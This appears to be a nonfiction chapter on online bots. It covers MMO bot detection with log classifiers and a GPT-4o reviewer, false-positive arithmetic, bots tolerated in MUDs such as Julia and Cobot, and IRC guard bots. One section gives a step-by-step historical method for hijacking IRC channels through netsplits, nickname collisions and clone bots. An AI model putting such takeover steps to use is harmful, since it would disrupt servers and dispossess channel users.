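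A game company also has evidence on its own servers. The server can log every time a character kills a monster, picks a flower or sends a message, so it can record a bot's actions even if the bot is undetectable on its owner's computer. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal game bot detection using user behavioral characteristics*, report that most companies had come to prefer this evidence. Collecting it requires no extra software on the player's machine and doesn't slow down or interrupt play.

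One study used 88 days of logs, from April to July 2010, from *Aion*, an MMO run by the South Korean company NCSOFT. In that period 49,739 characters played for more than three hours, and NCSOFT had identified 7,702 of them, about 15 per cent, as bots. The researchers described each character by 114 features. Some concerned the character alone, such as its playing time, money, number of internet addresses and how often it sat down to recover its health, and others concerned its dealings with other characters.

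Individual bots and people behaved very differently. People almost never harvested more than 1,000 items in a day, while 60 per cent of the bots harvested more than 5,000. Fighting other players for rank made up about three times as large a share of people's activity as of bots' activity, since bots had no use for rank.

The social measures are less obvious. To measure how varied a character's social life was, the researchers divided its contacts into seven kinds (parties, friendship, trade, private messages, mail, shops and guilds) and calculated

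H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the character's contacts that were of kind i. A character that only ever trades scores 0. One that divides its contacts equally between trade and mail scores 0.69, and one that spreads them evenly over all seven kinds scores 1.95. The table gives the averages for this measure and some other comparisons. "Clustering" is the tendency of a character's trading partners to trade with one another as well.

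| Measure in *Aion* | Bots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of social contact (H) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Share of actions that earned experience, items or money | nearly 50% | 33% |
| Average time in a party | over 4 h 10 min for 80% of them | under 2 h 20 min for 80% of them |
| Average links per character in the party network | 1.4 | 25.4 |
| Clustering in the trade network | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The bots had few partners, but those partners dealt heavily with one another. Five characters in the mail network mainly received items, which other bots sent them more than 6,000 times. This looks like a business with a warehouse, which no single character's behaviour would have revealed.

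The researchers then trained several kinds of classifier to separate the 7,702 from the rest. They kept the 62 most informative features, which worked almost as well as all 114. They trained each classifier on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every tenth. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the decisions of many decision trees and agreed with NCSOFT's list on 96.06 per cent of characters.

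Labelling every character in *Aion* a person would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, so a classifier could improve on that by only 15 points. The random forest correctly identified 99.5 per cent of the people but only 74 per cent of the listed bots. Of the characters it flagged, 95.6 per cent were on the list. Missing bots rather than flagging people is the right balance for a company afraid of punishing customers, but the 96 per cent accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors were divided.

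### Why a ban list is a poor answer key

All these percentages measure agreement with NCSOFT's list of banned accounts. The company gave accounts penalty points for abnormal activity and blocked those that accumulated enough. Kang and colleagues report that human staff had checked every ban, but they acknowledge that the list is incomplete because some bots escape the points system. The classifier is therefore marked wrong when it flags a bot that NCSOFT missed, and right when it flags a person whom NCSOFT banned by mistake.

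Kang and colleagues suggest that the accounts NCSOFT listed as people but their classifier flagged were really bots the company had not caught yet, and that the listed bots it cleared were people who used a bot only now and then. They looked at the first group week by week and found harvesting and party-playing bots there, so the explanation is partly right. But if every disagreement is put down to errors in NCSOFT's list, nothing in the data could show that the classifier was wrong.

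The list is also limited to bots that NCSOFT already knew how to detect. A classifier trained on it learns what those bots do, and its score doesn't measure how well it would detect a kind of bot that had never received a penalty point.

Chung and colleagues studied *Yul-Hyul-Gang-Ho Online*, a Korean MMO that sold its players a bot called the Box of Black Soul. Because the game's records showed who was using the bot, they did not have to rely on a list of banned accounts. In one month, one server had 20,543 human players and 10,282 bot players, and the bots accounted for more than three and a half times as much logged activity as the humans. Players had no reason to hide a permitted bot, so a detector that works in this game might do worse on owners who fear a ban.

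In the same study, Chung and colleagues criticised earlier log methods for applying one model to every player. Someone who loves fighting and someone who loves collecting leave very different logs, so a single rule will suit one of them badly. The researchers grouped characters by style of play and trained a separate detector for each group, which meant comparing a keen collector with bots that collect, not with the average player. They found this more accurate than using one detector for everyone.

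### Language models as second reviewers

NCSOFT's more recent method uses no labelled bots. In *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, Son and Kim (2025) looked for bots that raise characters through the early levels in bulk. For each character, they used only the number of minutes it spent on each level, up to level 50. Bots that follow the same optimised route produce nearly the same sequence, while people's sequences differ because they dawdle, explore and stop to sleep.

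The procedure has four steps:

1. A model converts each sequence of times into a point in an abstract space, so that similar sequences lie close together.
2. A clustering program picks out any group of at least three characters that lie very close to one another, and ignores the rest. Son and Kim chose three because bots in these games usually worked in groups of that size or larger.
3. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives the original times for each group together with written criteria, compares them step by step, and removes characters that look as if a person had levelled them.
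4. A game master examines a graph of the remaining characters' progress and decides whether to punish anyone.

Son and Kim trained the first model on three months of logs from three mobile MMOs, each with about 200,000 players a day, and tested the system on two weeks in January 2025. GPT-4o cut the daily list of suspects from about 92 to 50 in the first game, from 72 to 47 in the second and from 130 to 84 in the third.

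To judge whether the shorter lists were better, Son and Kim measured how similar the login patterns were within each group, a measure the system had not used. The minimum score, 1, suggests that one owner controls the whole group. After GPT-4o's review, the score fell from 2.66 to 1.80 in the first game, and it also fell in the other two. When they loosened the clustering in the first game so that it caught 512 characters a day, the score rose to 23, evidently because the groups now included many unrelated characters.

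This is decent indirect evidence that the model was removing the right characters. It does not give an error rate, because nobody knew independently which characters were bots. The system could have been missing most of them. Three friends who levelled together every evening might also look like a farm from their times and logins, and the game master would have to notice that they were not one.

The division of labour still makes sense. GPT-4o was unreliable when Son and Kim gave it the raw logs and had it do the whole job, but it was useful for checking a short list. The graphs gave the game masters evidence they could explain. This matters to NCSOFT because punished players sometimes sue, and saying only that a model put them in a cluster is a weak defence.

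### Why most of the accused may be innocent

Suppose a game has 100,000 accounts, 2 per cent of them bots, and a detector correctly classifies 96 per cent of bots and 96 per cent of people. It flags 1,920 of the 2,000 bots, but also 3,920 of the 98,000 people. Only about a third of the flagged accounts are bots, so a company that banned them all would ban about two human customers for every bot.

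This is the arithmetic that protected Julia, seen from the company's side. When bots are rare, even a small rate of error on people yields many wrongly suspected people, because there are so many people to be wrong about. The share of flagged accounts that are really bots is

b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the proportion of accounts that are bots, s is the proportion of bots that the detector flags, and f is the proportion of people that it flags. The surest way to improve the result is to reduce f.

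| | Right on 96% of people | Right on 99.9% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged, out of 2,000 | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| People flagged, out of 98,000 | 3,920 | 98 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are bots | 33% | 95% |

The proportion of flagged accounts that are really bots depends on how common bots are in the game. The *Aion* classifier flagged about 0.5 per cent of people and 74 per cent of bots. Bots made up 15 per cent of the characters, so nearly everything it flagged was on the ban list. In the imaginary game, where bots are 2 per cent of the characters, the same detector would flag roughly 1,480 bots and 490 people, so one accused account in four would belong to an innocent player. A company therefore cannot expect a success rate published for one game to hold in its own, particularly if earlier bans have removed most of the bots.

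Flagging fewer people by mistake usually means missing more bots. The *Aion* classifier missed a quarter of them, and Son and Kim chose the strictest setting they tried. A host can reasonably accept missing some bots if it treats a flag as a reason to look more closely. Game masters can work through fifty suspects a day, but if there are nearly six thousand, somebody will be tempted to ban them all with one command.

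### The people wrongly suspected

Players who suspect one another don't know how often they are wrong, and some of them use very bad evidence. Nick Yee surveyed players of online games and collected their accounts of dealing with supposed gold farmers. His *Yi-Shan-Guan* (2006) shows that many players had decided that gold farmers were Chinese and then treated signs of being Chinese as proof of farming. They suspected these characters of working for money, not necessarily of being programs. But the characters they suspected repeated the same task in the same place and did not chat in English, and players recognised bots by the same signs.

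One player said he tested probable farmers in high-level areas by asking them to stop. He lured monsters onto those who answered in Chinese and left alone those who answered in English or any other language. He was judging them by their language, since the farming was the same in either case.

Some players used an even cruder rule. A French-Canadian player of *World of Warcraft* used to reply in French to get rid of people who pestered him. When a stranger begged him for gold, he replied politely that he did not speak English. The stranger swore at him, called him a Chinese farmer and threatened to report him.

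Other players told Yee of racial slurs in the public chat, and some described killing suspected farmers repeatedly where the game allowed it. One guessed that about half of those accused were just people who spoke little English. Yee's stories come from players who chose to tell them, so they show what happened to some people but not how often it happened. Yee did not deny that many gold farmers were in China. The mistake, a nastier form of the one in the previous example, was to conclude from this that a particular Chinese speaker was a farmer. Most Chinese speakers in a game may be playing for fun, even if most of its farmers speak Chinese.

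Another of Yee's respondents objected to treating long hours as evidence of farming. She pointed out that players who accused someone of farming because they had seen that person in the same spot for eight hours must have been there for eight hours themselves.

Human gold farmers can also look like bots in activity logs. One farmer told a player that he worked 16 hours a day and lost his pay if he missed his quota. Yee summarises reports of several workers sharing one account, and if they take turns, the character can stay active around the clock. It could stay in the bot spot for a week, repeating one profitable circuit and trading with a few colleagues, with a person directing every action. Whether a person or a program is playing may not matter to a company that forbids both farming and bots, but it should matter to a researcher counting programs, because some of the "bots" on a ban list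 may be people working in shifts.

Players who learned who the farmers were had generally talked to them. An 18-year-old woman who answered farmers in Cantonese made friends with several and learned about their quotas. Another respondent, who knew a little Chinese, chatted with a farmer who kept setting off dungeon traps to reach the treasure, and he gave her a potion from his loot. In 2006, conversation was still the best way for one player to tell whether another was a person, if they shared a language.

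### What still works when the bot can talk

Conversation is now by far the weakest of the old tests, since judges in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for human more often than they did real people. The judges had only five minutes and might have done better with more time. But a game master's visit is even shorter, and it was designed to catch programs that could not reply sensibly at all. An AI agent can understand a message with a typo, discuss the news if its owner gives it access, and apologise for a slow reply. It can also answer in Chinese, French or English, so players who judge by language will keep accusing foreigners and miss fluent programs.

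CAPTCHAs have a related weakness, because they depend on small tasks that people do easily and computers do badly, and fewer such tasks remain as computers improve. Making the puzzles harder shifts more of the burden onto honest players.

Inspecting the player's computer can reveal a bot no matter how well it talks. But inspection works best against a product that thousands of customers have installed, such as Glider. It works poorly against an agent that one owner has put together from general-purpose software, because people who have never used a bot may have the same software. To learn what that software was doing, the host would have to look further into the player's affairs than Warden did.

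Log-based detection holds up better against bots that can converse, at least where owners run them for money. Son and Kim's system doesn't use chat, so a hundred accounts that reach each level in the same number of minutes will cluster together however well they talk. The trading network that Kang and colleagues found is even harder to hide through conversation, because a farm has to collect its goods somewhere before it can sell them. Kang and colleagues' measures of sociability are less reliable, because they worked only while bots had no reason to befriend strangers, as in 2010. A talkative agent could have as varied a social life as any player.

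Both studies examined bots that repeated profitable actions, and neither tested agents that converse and choose their own steps. An agent that chooses where to go may not follow the same route as its neighbours, and a single agent cannot form a group of three. The learned imitations in *Korona:Nemesis* fooled the other players. The game's logs might have revealed more than the players saw, but the experiment did not test that.

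Bots are hardest to detect in places made for talk. A chat channel has no levels or monsters and often nothing to sell, so an observer has little to judge an account by except its conversation and the hours it keeps. An account that stays attentive for four days straight is as suspicious there as it was on DruidMUCK, although several people may be sharing it. An agent that joins for an hour in the evening wouldn't stand out this way, and a host may have to rely on its owner to label it honestly.

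## Why some communities kept the bots they found

Many players who recognised Julia as a bot made no attempt to get rid of it, and it was still running after more than three years. They tolerated it, because they knew about it and somebody could have removed it. Lara was not tolerating a bot, because she took Julia for a dull hockey fan. Glider survived in *World of Warcraft* without being tolerated, because Blizzard wanted it gone but could seldom detect it.

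Welcoming a bot is different from tolerating one, because people who welcome a bot don't find it a nuisance. Linda Julien, a programmer and experienced player known on MUDs as Leira, knew that Julia was a bot, but told Foner during one of Julia's long absences for maintenance that she really missed her.

People in one community can hold several of these attitudes toward the same bot. An administrator can delete its account, but an ordinary user can often only stop reading its messages. In the text world LambdaMOO, for example, users can "gag" a character or object to hide everything it produces. An administrator may therefore tolerate a bot that some users welcome and others can only ignore.

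### What Julia offered

Julia had visited 1,605 rooms on Time Traveller, the MUD where Foner first used it. If a player asked the way somewhere, Julia listed the exits to take, such as south, 7, airlock, 9, up, down. It could answer at once because it spent most of its time exploring and mapping. As a newcomer, Foner came to depend on Julia so much that he once stayed off Time Traveller because it was offline. He trusted its memory for routes more than other players' and didn't like to interrupt strangers.

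Many MUDs had no mail system, so Julia carried messages. At one count it was holding 144 messages for 98 players. It watched the list of connected players, and when a recipient appeared, it generally walked to their room and delivered the message. It could also report where it had last seen someone, even six weeks earlier.

Julia also gave away small sums of money. TinyMUDs charged players for building, which kept their creations from outgrowing the computer's disk, and Julia collected many coins as it explored. It first told Foner that he was too new and should ask again in an hour, and later gave him 22 pennies. Another player told him that Julia gave more to people who said please.

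Julia's manners also mattered. It mostly stayed silent unless someone addressed it, and it answered a whisper with a whisper. It paused for a second or two between rooms to avoid flooding the server with commands. If nobody spoke to it for a few minutes, it tapped its foot and left. It sold quotations from its collection for a penny each, which discouraged anyone from copying them all. It refused for days to speak to a player who had killed it, but a payment of a hundred pennies usually ended the refusal.

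Foner remarked that most bots needed social skills of this kind or they were soon "relegated to the scrapheap", whereas ill-mannered people were harder to get rid of. He didn't name any of the discarded bots, so this is an experienced observer's impression and not a count. The claim is plausible, though, because a community loses much less by removing a bot than by expelling a person.

### Cobot in the Living Room

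Cobot's makers, a group at AT&T Shannon Labs, kept figures on how people treated it. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues described the bot's first months in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2000) and its later activity in a longer paper with the same main title (2006).

LambdaMOO, which Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990, is laid out as a mansion. Cobot connected as an ordinary user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty people. Guests arrived in a closet next door, and one later admitted to having once mistaken Cobot for a person. The regulars had been warned, because Charles Isbell, using the name HFh, had spent several months there making friends, learning the etiquette and raising the idea of such a bot. He and his colleagues brought Cobot in only after convincing themselves that it would not be completely unwelcome.

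At first Cobot interacted with users only to answer one or two questions about why it was there, and about 3 in every 1,000 events in the room were directed at it. People on LambdaMOO act by typing verbs such as "hug", "poke" and "zap", many of which users have invented. Meanwhile, Cobot counted which verbs each person used and received, and which verbs each pair of people used on one another. After a month, its makers let users ask about the results, and interactions with Cobot rose to over 50 in every 1,000 events, more than double the figure for the next most popular character or object in the room.

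When HFh asked how he stood with a user called Buster, Cobot replied that Buster was fourteenth on his list of playmates, while he was first on Buster's. Cobot also measured how alike two people's behaviour was, using

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times that the two people used verb i. The result is 1 if they used the same verbs in the same proportions and 0 if they had no verbs in common. HFh and Buster scored 95.9 per cent. Without the common verbs for speaking they scored only 58.3 per cent, so much of the likeness came from the fact that both of them talked a lot.

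People took the figures to heart, or at least pretended to. When a user called Gabaldon learned that Sparklebug ranked seventh on Gabaldon's list but Gabaldon ranked only nineteenth on Sparklebug's, Gabaldon announced that the two couldn't play together so much any more. Others competed to become Cobot's favourite playmate or the most hugged person in the room. Another user, Spitboy, used Cobot to find people like himself to talk to. Cobot's makers added the comparative rankings to encourage this sort of behaviour.

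They later gave Cobot more to say by having it answer with sentences it picked from long documents by matching words. The documents included the manifesto of the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, and the script of *Planet of the Apes*. Interaction rose steeply again, and one user complained that the bot was turning into a communist.

High usage is weaker evidence of approval than it looks. The Living Room also contained the Cockatoo, an artificial bird that repeated things it had overheard, and people interacted with it mostly to silence it. Kicks and spankings counted as interactions with Cobot, just as hugs did. A better sign that people liked Cobot is that they brought others into the room to play with it.

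### Learning from rewards

Up to this point Cobot had mostly waited for others to begin. Its makers then used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn rewards, to teach it when to speak up. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise sport or politics in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people whom it had never seen interact. It could also start either of two kinds of "roll call", a local game in which someone calls out a phrase and everyone who agrees joins in.
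2. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish". Hugs and spankings also counted, but for less.
3. Cobot attributed any such response to the latest of these actions, until it took another.
4. It learned separate preferences for each user and acted on a mixture of the preferences of whoever was present, so that one enthusiast could not train it for everybody.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback on 3,171, or 5 per cent. The feedback came from 254 people, of whom 218 responded 20 times or fewer. One woman, User M, responded 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. She loved roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for her 99 per cent of the time. Its behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls when she came in and back when she left. For most people it learned no clear preference.

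The average reward fell over the months, which would normally mean that the learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues argued instead that people's tastes change and that satisfied users stop giving feedback. User M's behavior supports the second explanation, since she gave less feedback even as Cobot learned what she liked. But people who were bored with Cobot would also have stopped responding. Nineteen out of twenty actions drew no reward or punishment, and we can't tell from the figures how often that was because users were satisfied.

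The method also gave the most influence to people willing to train a bot. Someone who wished Cobot had never come could punish it for a particular roll call, and might in time have taught it to keep quiet, but could not vote on whether it should be there.

### Being counted and quoted

Residents' first worries were about privacy, raised sometimes as a joke and sometimes quite seriously. According to Isbell and colleagues, people would put up with an intrusive object in a public room as long as they didn't think anyone was recording them for unfriendly purposes. Cobot kept counts on everyone it saw there, so its acceptance depended on whether people trusted its makers' purposes.

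Other residents complained that Cobot cluttered their screens. Isbell and colleagues reported in 2000 that some thought it had "irreparably changed the nature of the Living Room". In their 2006 account, the researchers left out the word "irreparably" but added a complaint from some female characters that Cobot was attracting more young men. The makers couldn't tell whether this was true.

Cobot's makers took some precautions against both problems. Cobot noted only what happened in its presence and did not repeat people's remarks verbatim. Users could generally ask only about themselves, and Cobot whispered the answer unless they told it to speak aloud. This was not always enough, so the makers added a command that let any user stop Cobot from speaking aloud to anybody for a while. They also let a group of regulars tell Cobot to ignore particular people. By 2006 there was also an opt-out command,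 which is not among the safeguards listed in 2000. Cobot excluded anyone who used this command from its statistics but still replied if they spoke to it.

These rules protected the person asking better than the people asked about. HFh's question was about himself, but he also learned from the answer where he stood in Buster's affections. Whispering the answer kept it from the rest of the room, but Buster had no say in whether HFh received it.

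The rule against quoting people also had a gap. To start a roll call, Cobot took a noun or verb phrase from something someone had recently said and announced it to the room. A speaker might well recognise a whole phrase, though a single noun would reveal little.

The opt-out suited regulars better than guests, who did not know the command existed. Regulars could also have someone ignored, and might do this to a newcomer who kept asking Cobot questions aloud. Isbell and colleagues thought it debatable whether such people or the bot were to blame for the noise.

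### Pt. MOOt

Allan Alford, a student at the University of Texas, ran Pt. MOOt, a MOO set up as an experimental city. According to Leonard, bots at one point made up more than half its population. Some provided city services, while others played prostitutes who propositioned the citizens or beggars who would not leave until someone paid them. In a simulated city, such characters are part of the setting and are close to non-player characters.

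In 1994, the Barney Bots, which appeared as men in purple dinosaur suits, began wandering around Pt. MOOt singing "I Love You, You Love Me". Some human players began hunting them, but the bots multiplied faster than the hunters could kill them. Eventually Alford, the city's chief administrator, had to step in.

Leonard doesn't explain how the Barney Bots multiplied, but a simple model shows why hunting might have failed. Suppose each bot makes r copies of itself an hour and the hunters kill h bots an hour. Once there are more than h ÷ r bots, their number keeps growing. If the hunters can kill 60 an hour and each bot copies itself once an hour, they can wipe out a population of 50 but not one of 70. Above the threshold, the growth can be stopped only by someone able to stop the copying, who on Pt. MOOt was Alford.

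The uncontrolled growth of the Barney Bots, and not simply the proportion of bots in the city, forced him to act. Pt. MOOt eventually closed because of funding problems.

### Useful, restrained and traceable

These cases suggest that communities tolerate bots that are useful, restrained and traceable to an owner. Any bot causes problems for the people around it, such as server load, clutter or unease. Restraint keeps these problems small, and usefulness gives people a reason to put up with them. If people can find the bot's owner, they can complain and get the bot changed without having to remove it.

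The evidence that communities kept bots because they were useful is mixed. Foner and Julien valued Julia for its help and its company, and Cobot became popular when it had something to tell people. But LambdaMOO also kept Cobot while it did very little, so a useless bot can survive if it is quiet. Usefulness can even make a bot harder to tolerate. Cobot's counting gave people a reason to chatter in front of it, and its makers thought this had made the Living Room noisier.

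The evidence that restraint mattered is stronger. The Barney Bots showed none, and Alford had to intervene. Before Cobot began to speak unprompted in the Living Room, its makers tested it in a private room with a few friendly users to find out how often it should talk. What counts as restraint depends on the place, though, since a beggar who refuses to leave belongs in a simulated city but would be a nuisance in a chat room.

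Foner saw how an owner could be useful when he met Xeglon, a bot built from Julia's publicly available relative, Colin. He gave Xeglon a coin, and it thanked him but then reported that his total was nothing. When he asked who had written it, Xeglon named a player called elthar, so Foner dictated a bug report for it to pass on. By the next day, elthar had sent a civil reply explaining that Xeglon's money went straight to its owner, so the bot's own count was always zero. Elthar hadn't bothered to fix this.

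Cobot's users were luckier, because Isbell was often in the Living Room, answering questions and taking requests for new features, and his group changed the bot when people complained. But Julia and Cobot were also useful and fairly restrained as well as traceable, so we can't tell from their survival how much traceability alone mattered. We can't tell from the Barney Bots either, because Leonard names no owner for them and Alford was able to act without one.

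The sample is also biased in the bots' favor. An admirer wrote about Julia, and Cobot's makers wrote about Cobot. If users had thrown out a bot that was useful, polite and easy to trace, it would have been less likely to get its own paper.

### The records behind the services

The strongest objection to judging bots by these conditions is that some of their most useful functions depended on watching people. Before Foner met Lara, he asked Julia about her. Julia gave him Lara's description, the date it had first seen her and a word she had once spoken. This was useful to Foner, but Lara had not agreed to let Julia keep a file on her.

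The objection applies to some services much more than to others:

| Service | What the bot had to record | Whom the record was about |
|---|---|---|
| Julia's directions | Rooms and exits | Nobody |
| Julia's messages | A text and two names | The sender and the recipient |
| Julia's news of who was about | When and where it saw people | Everyone it noticed |
| Julia's gossip | Things people said | Anyone it overheard |
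| Cobot's rankings | Who did what to whom | Everyone in the room with it |

Julia could tell Foner where Leira had been six weeks earlier only because it had noted her whereabouts before he asked. Cobot also needed records of this kind to produce its rankings. Julia could have guided players through all 1,605 rooms without remembering anyone, and it could have deleted each message after delivering it.

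When some users opt out, the others therefore lose something too, because Cobot can compare two people only if it is counting both. If a fraction q of users, chosen at random, opt out, Cobot can still compare (1 − q)² of the pairs, so it loses 36 per cent of the pairs when a fifth of users opt out. It would be reasonable to accept that loss to protect their privacy, but it gives the makers of such a bot a reason not to advertise the opt-out command.

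Restraint doesn't answer the objection, because a quiet bot can record as much as a noisy one and people are more likely to forget it is there. Leonard noted that bots of Julia's family could serve as secretaries, keeping a log of every conversation, or as spies that told one visitor what two others had said. The same program could do either job, and the difference lay in whether the people recorded knew about the log and who was allowed to read it.

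Julia gave a warning of sorts, but only on request. A player who asked it to sing its song would hear that it was "always logging on the sly" and that they should be careful what they said and did. Foner thought the song served a real purpose because it told people what Julia did, but a newcomer had no reason to ask for it.

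## Bots as guards and weapons on Internet Relay Chat

By the mid-1990s, many people on IRC believed they could not keep a channel without a bot. A channel operator could remove people, lock the channel and appoint other operators, but lost operator status on disconnecting. Someone whose connection dropped for ten seconds came back as an ordinary user and had to ask another operator to restore that status, if there was one left to ask. A program that stayed connected all night therefore had an advantage over any person.

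*La co-construction d'un dispositif sociotechnique de communication* (Latzko-Toth, 2010) is the fullest account of what followed. Latzko-Toth, a communication researcher in Montreal, read the archives of four mailing lists and two Usenet groups and interviewed about a dozen of IRC's developers.

### How to steal a channel

The servers in an IRC network keep a common record of who is in which channel. When a link between servers failed, the network split in two, and each part carried on with its own copy of the record. When the link came back, the servers merged the copies, and everyone kept whatever status they had held on their own side. The servers had no way of telling whose claim was older. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

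1. Wait for a split, or cause one by crashing a server.
2. Join the channel on the side where it has no members. The server treats it as new and makes the first arrival its operator.
3. Wait for the link to return. The servers merge the two channels, and the attacker is now an operator of the real one.
4. Remove the other operators' status before they can react, throw everyone out, and set the channel to admit one user only.

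Attackers could also exploit the rule that two users could not share a nickname. If the servers found a duplicate when they rejoined, they disconnected both users. An attacker could give a spare connection the nickname of a channel operator on the other side of the split, so that the servers would disconnect the operator along with it.

All of this needed good timing but little judgment, so it was easy to automate. Latzko-Toth describes attackers using bots that held several connections at once, known as clones, or groups of bots working together.

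IRC operators, who looked after the servers, could take over channels more directly. They could disconnect any user with the command KILL and cut off a server with SQUIT, so they could remove a channel's operators and create a split whenever they liked. In the early years of EFnet, then the main IRC network, they carried out most of the takeovers.

### The fight over #gayteen

Carlo Wood, a Dutch user, started the channel #gayteen for gay teenagers. It had two rules: no sex talk, and no operator status for anyone who was not a teenager. IRC operators who disliked channels for gay people regularly attacked them, but one of #gayteen's attackers was a regular of the channel. He was an IRC operator who was furious that he was too old to become a channel operator.

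In the transcript of Undernet's 1998 birthday event, Wood says he learned Unix and the C programming language in three weeks, then spent 400 hours writing "warbots" to keep control of the channel. By about spring 1993, his bot could hold nine connections at once. If an IRC operator disconnected several of them, a remaining connection could restore the others' status faster than a person could type the next command.

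The bot also asked newcomers their age and stored the answer with their nickname and address, collecting ages from 20,000 accounts. Wood noticed that people who first said they were 21 often came back under another name and said 13. The records helped him apply the rule about operators, but they were also a large file on young people in a gay channel, kept by the person who ran the bot, and were much more sensitive than Julia's logs.

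### Eggdrop

Another #gayteen user, Robey Pointer, began writing Eggdrop around December 1993. The bot stayed in the channel permanently, gave operator status to people on its owner's list, and removed that status from anyone else who acquired it. According to Eggheads, Eggdrop grew out of an unfinished bot called Unrest, which was meant to answer requests for help from other bots.

Owners could link several Eggdrops so that the bots shared lists of friends and banned users and restored one another's status, which made a takeover much harder. For example, if an attack had a 90 per cent chance of knocking out each bot, and the attempts were independent, it would remove all of ten linked guards only about 35 per cent of the time. Real attempts were not independent, because crashing one server removed every bot connected through it, so it made sense to spread the guards over several servers.

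Attackers could use linked bots too. Pointer had released Eggdrop's code under a free licence and included a scripting language, so anyone could adapt it for another purpose. Attackers did not need to change much, because an Eggdrop enforces its owner's list in the same way whether or not the owner stole the channel.

Stronger guard bots also gave attackers more reason to attack the servers. By October 2000 an Undernet administrator was complaining that groups running bots for other people's channels were "taking over channels and crashing servers to regain ops". Such a crash disrupted everyone on the server, including people who had never heard of the disputed channel.

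Many owners could not write a bot, so they ran one that somebody else had written. Some of these bots, perhaps including ones installed as guards, had backdoors that let the people who wrote them take over the owner's computer and use it to attack servers.

Wood concluded that no bot could reliably protect a channel while the servers could not distinguish old operators from new ones. He proposed recording when each channel and nickname was created, so that the older claim would take precedence after a split. EFnet's administrators rejected the idea, which was reportedly one of his reasons for moving to Undernet, a younger network that adopted timestamps in 1993.

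### EFnet bans the bots

EFnet's operators held that nobody owned a nickname or a channel. In their view, a group that lost its channel could start another, and operators should not have to judge who had been in the right. Operators had often stolen channels themselves, so the rule was reasonable, but it left users to defend their own channels, and many used bots to do so.

In 1994 some administrators formed an alliance of servers that banned bots. Helen Rose, an influential EFnet operator who wrote its guide for users, said she banned all bots because there was no way to tell good ones from bad. Other administrators complained that bots used up capacity that people needed. Rose's guide also warned, correctly, that every guard bot would fail at some point, but this was little help to someone who expected to lose the channel sooner without one.

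Each ban covered only the administrator's own server. Since all the servers shared the same channels, a bot that connected through one permissive server could guard or attack a channel full of people whose own servers banned bots. In May 1996, a user looking for such a server asked on the newsgroup alt.irc which EFnet servers currently allowed a simple Eggdrop bot. Ron Ritzman parodied the question by asking which ones currently allowed chatting, and added, "Is it actually possible to chat without running a bot?"

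IRC administrators found it hard to discipline a single server. According to Doug McLaren, who helped run IRC, the administrator of the New York server Stealth released 4,000 clones on 1 January 1996 to wish the channels a happy new year. Other administrators punished Stealth by disconnecting it from the network, but Michael Lawrie, who ran British Telecom's server, reconnected it through his own, as he did after its other offences.

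Latzko-Toth found that requests on alt.irc for help with bots seemed to peak in spring 1996, two years after the alliance formed. One channel operator explained that April: "A bot is the ONLY way I have to properly run my channel!" The requests are good evidence that the ban had not ended the demand for bots. They do not show how many bots EFnet would have had without a ban, since nobody counted them before and after.

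EFnet's developers tried to repair the servers. The Americans mostly favoured timestamps like Wood's. Many Europeans preferred a scheme by Christophe Kalt, which locked the nicknames and abandoned channels affected by a split for 15 minutes, so the servers never had to compare competing claims. Either scheme would work only if every server adopted it. This disagreement, and another over when IRC operators could use KILL, broke the network in two in July 1996, when most of the European servers left to form IRCnet.

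Kalt had warned that timestamps would lead people to demand an official service for protecting channels, and on EFnet he was right. In July 2001 the network introduced ChanFix, a bot that scored operators by how long they had been present in a channel. If a channel lost all its operators, ChanFix restored operator status to the five people present with the highest scores. Nobody had to register, so EFnet could still say that nobody owned a channel. One user complained that ChanFix still created owners, but with a list that kept changing.

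### Undernet supplies one

Undernet was more open to bots from the start. It grew partly out of a small network that Danny Mitchell, a student in Oklahoma, set up in October 1992 to test bots. Undernet's administrators left the rules on bots to each server, but many agreed that a well-behaved bot should speak only when spoken to, and then only in private. They also agreed that it should be identified as a bot, be traceable to its owner, and not reconnect after an IRC operator had removed it.

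Undernet's operators also wanted to help people whose channels had been stolen. In August 1993 they introduced Uworld, a bot attached to a specially modified server. Any IRC operator could use it to repair a channel, but had to give a reason, which the system recorded. Uworld helped the victims of takeovers, but operators decided who the victims were, and some operators had channels of their own. In January 1995 Wood objected that an operator had recently used Uworld to lift a ban on himself.

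Robin Thellend, a student in Montreal, designed a bot called X as a more impartial replacement for private guard bots. It went online on 17 February 1995. (The script of Undernet's birthday event dates X to 1992, but also gives January 1995 as the date when people first heard of the idea.) Thellend designed X to look like the bots that users already knew. "Instead of a server op, they see a user op," he explained. X requested its powers from Uworld, so a rival could not shut X out of a channel by removing its operator status.

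Applicants for X had to name ten supporters and answer any objections from the channel's users before a committee would install it. Wood found this unfriendly and bureaucratic because he thought that whoever created a channel owned it. Thellend preferred the word "manager" because he saw a channel as a service that someone offered to its users, and he thought a person could not own a service.

Mitchell hoped that X would remove the need for the "hundreds of warbots" appearing on the network. Even before X was running, several administrators wanted to go further and ban private guard bots. Others asked who would decide which bots were necessary. Private guards did not disappear, whatever individual servers decided. In 2000, unofficial services were lending bots to channels that could not or would not register, often for a fee, and a few groups gradually gained control of hundreds of channels.

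X was popular. By 1998, more than 10,000 channels were registered with X and its twin, W, which shared the work, and by January 2001 there were about 15,000. These figures reflect demand for an official guard, but they don't measure how many people gave up a private one. At first, registration took four to six weeks, during which users could lose a channel several times. A website cut the wait to 10 to 12 days in October 1996, but four years later an administrator reported that users "absolutely hate" the channel service and would rather risk using an unauthorised lender.

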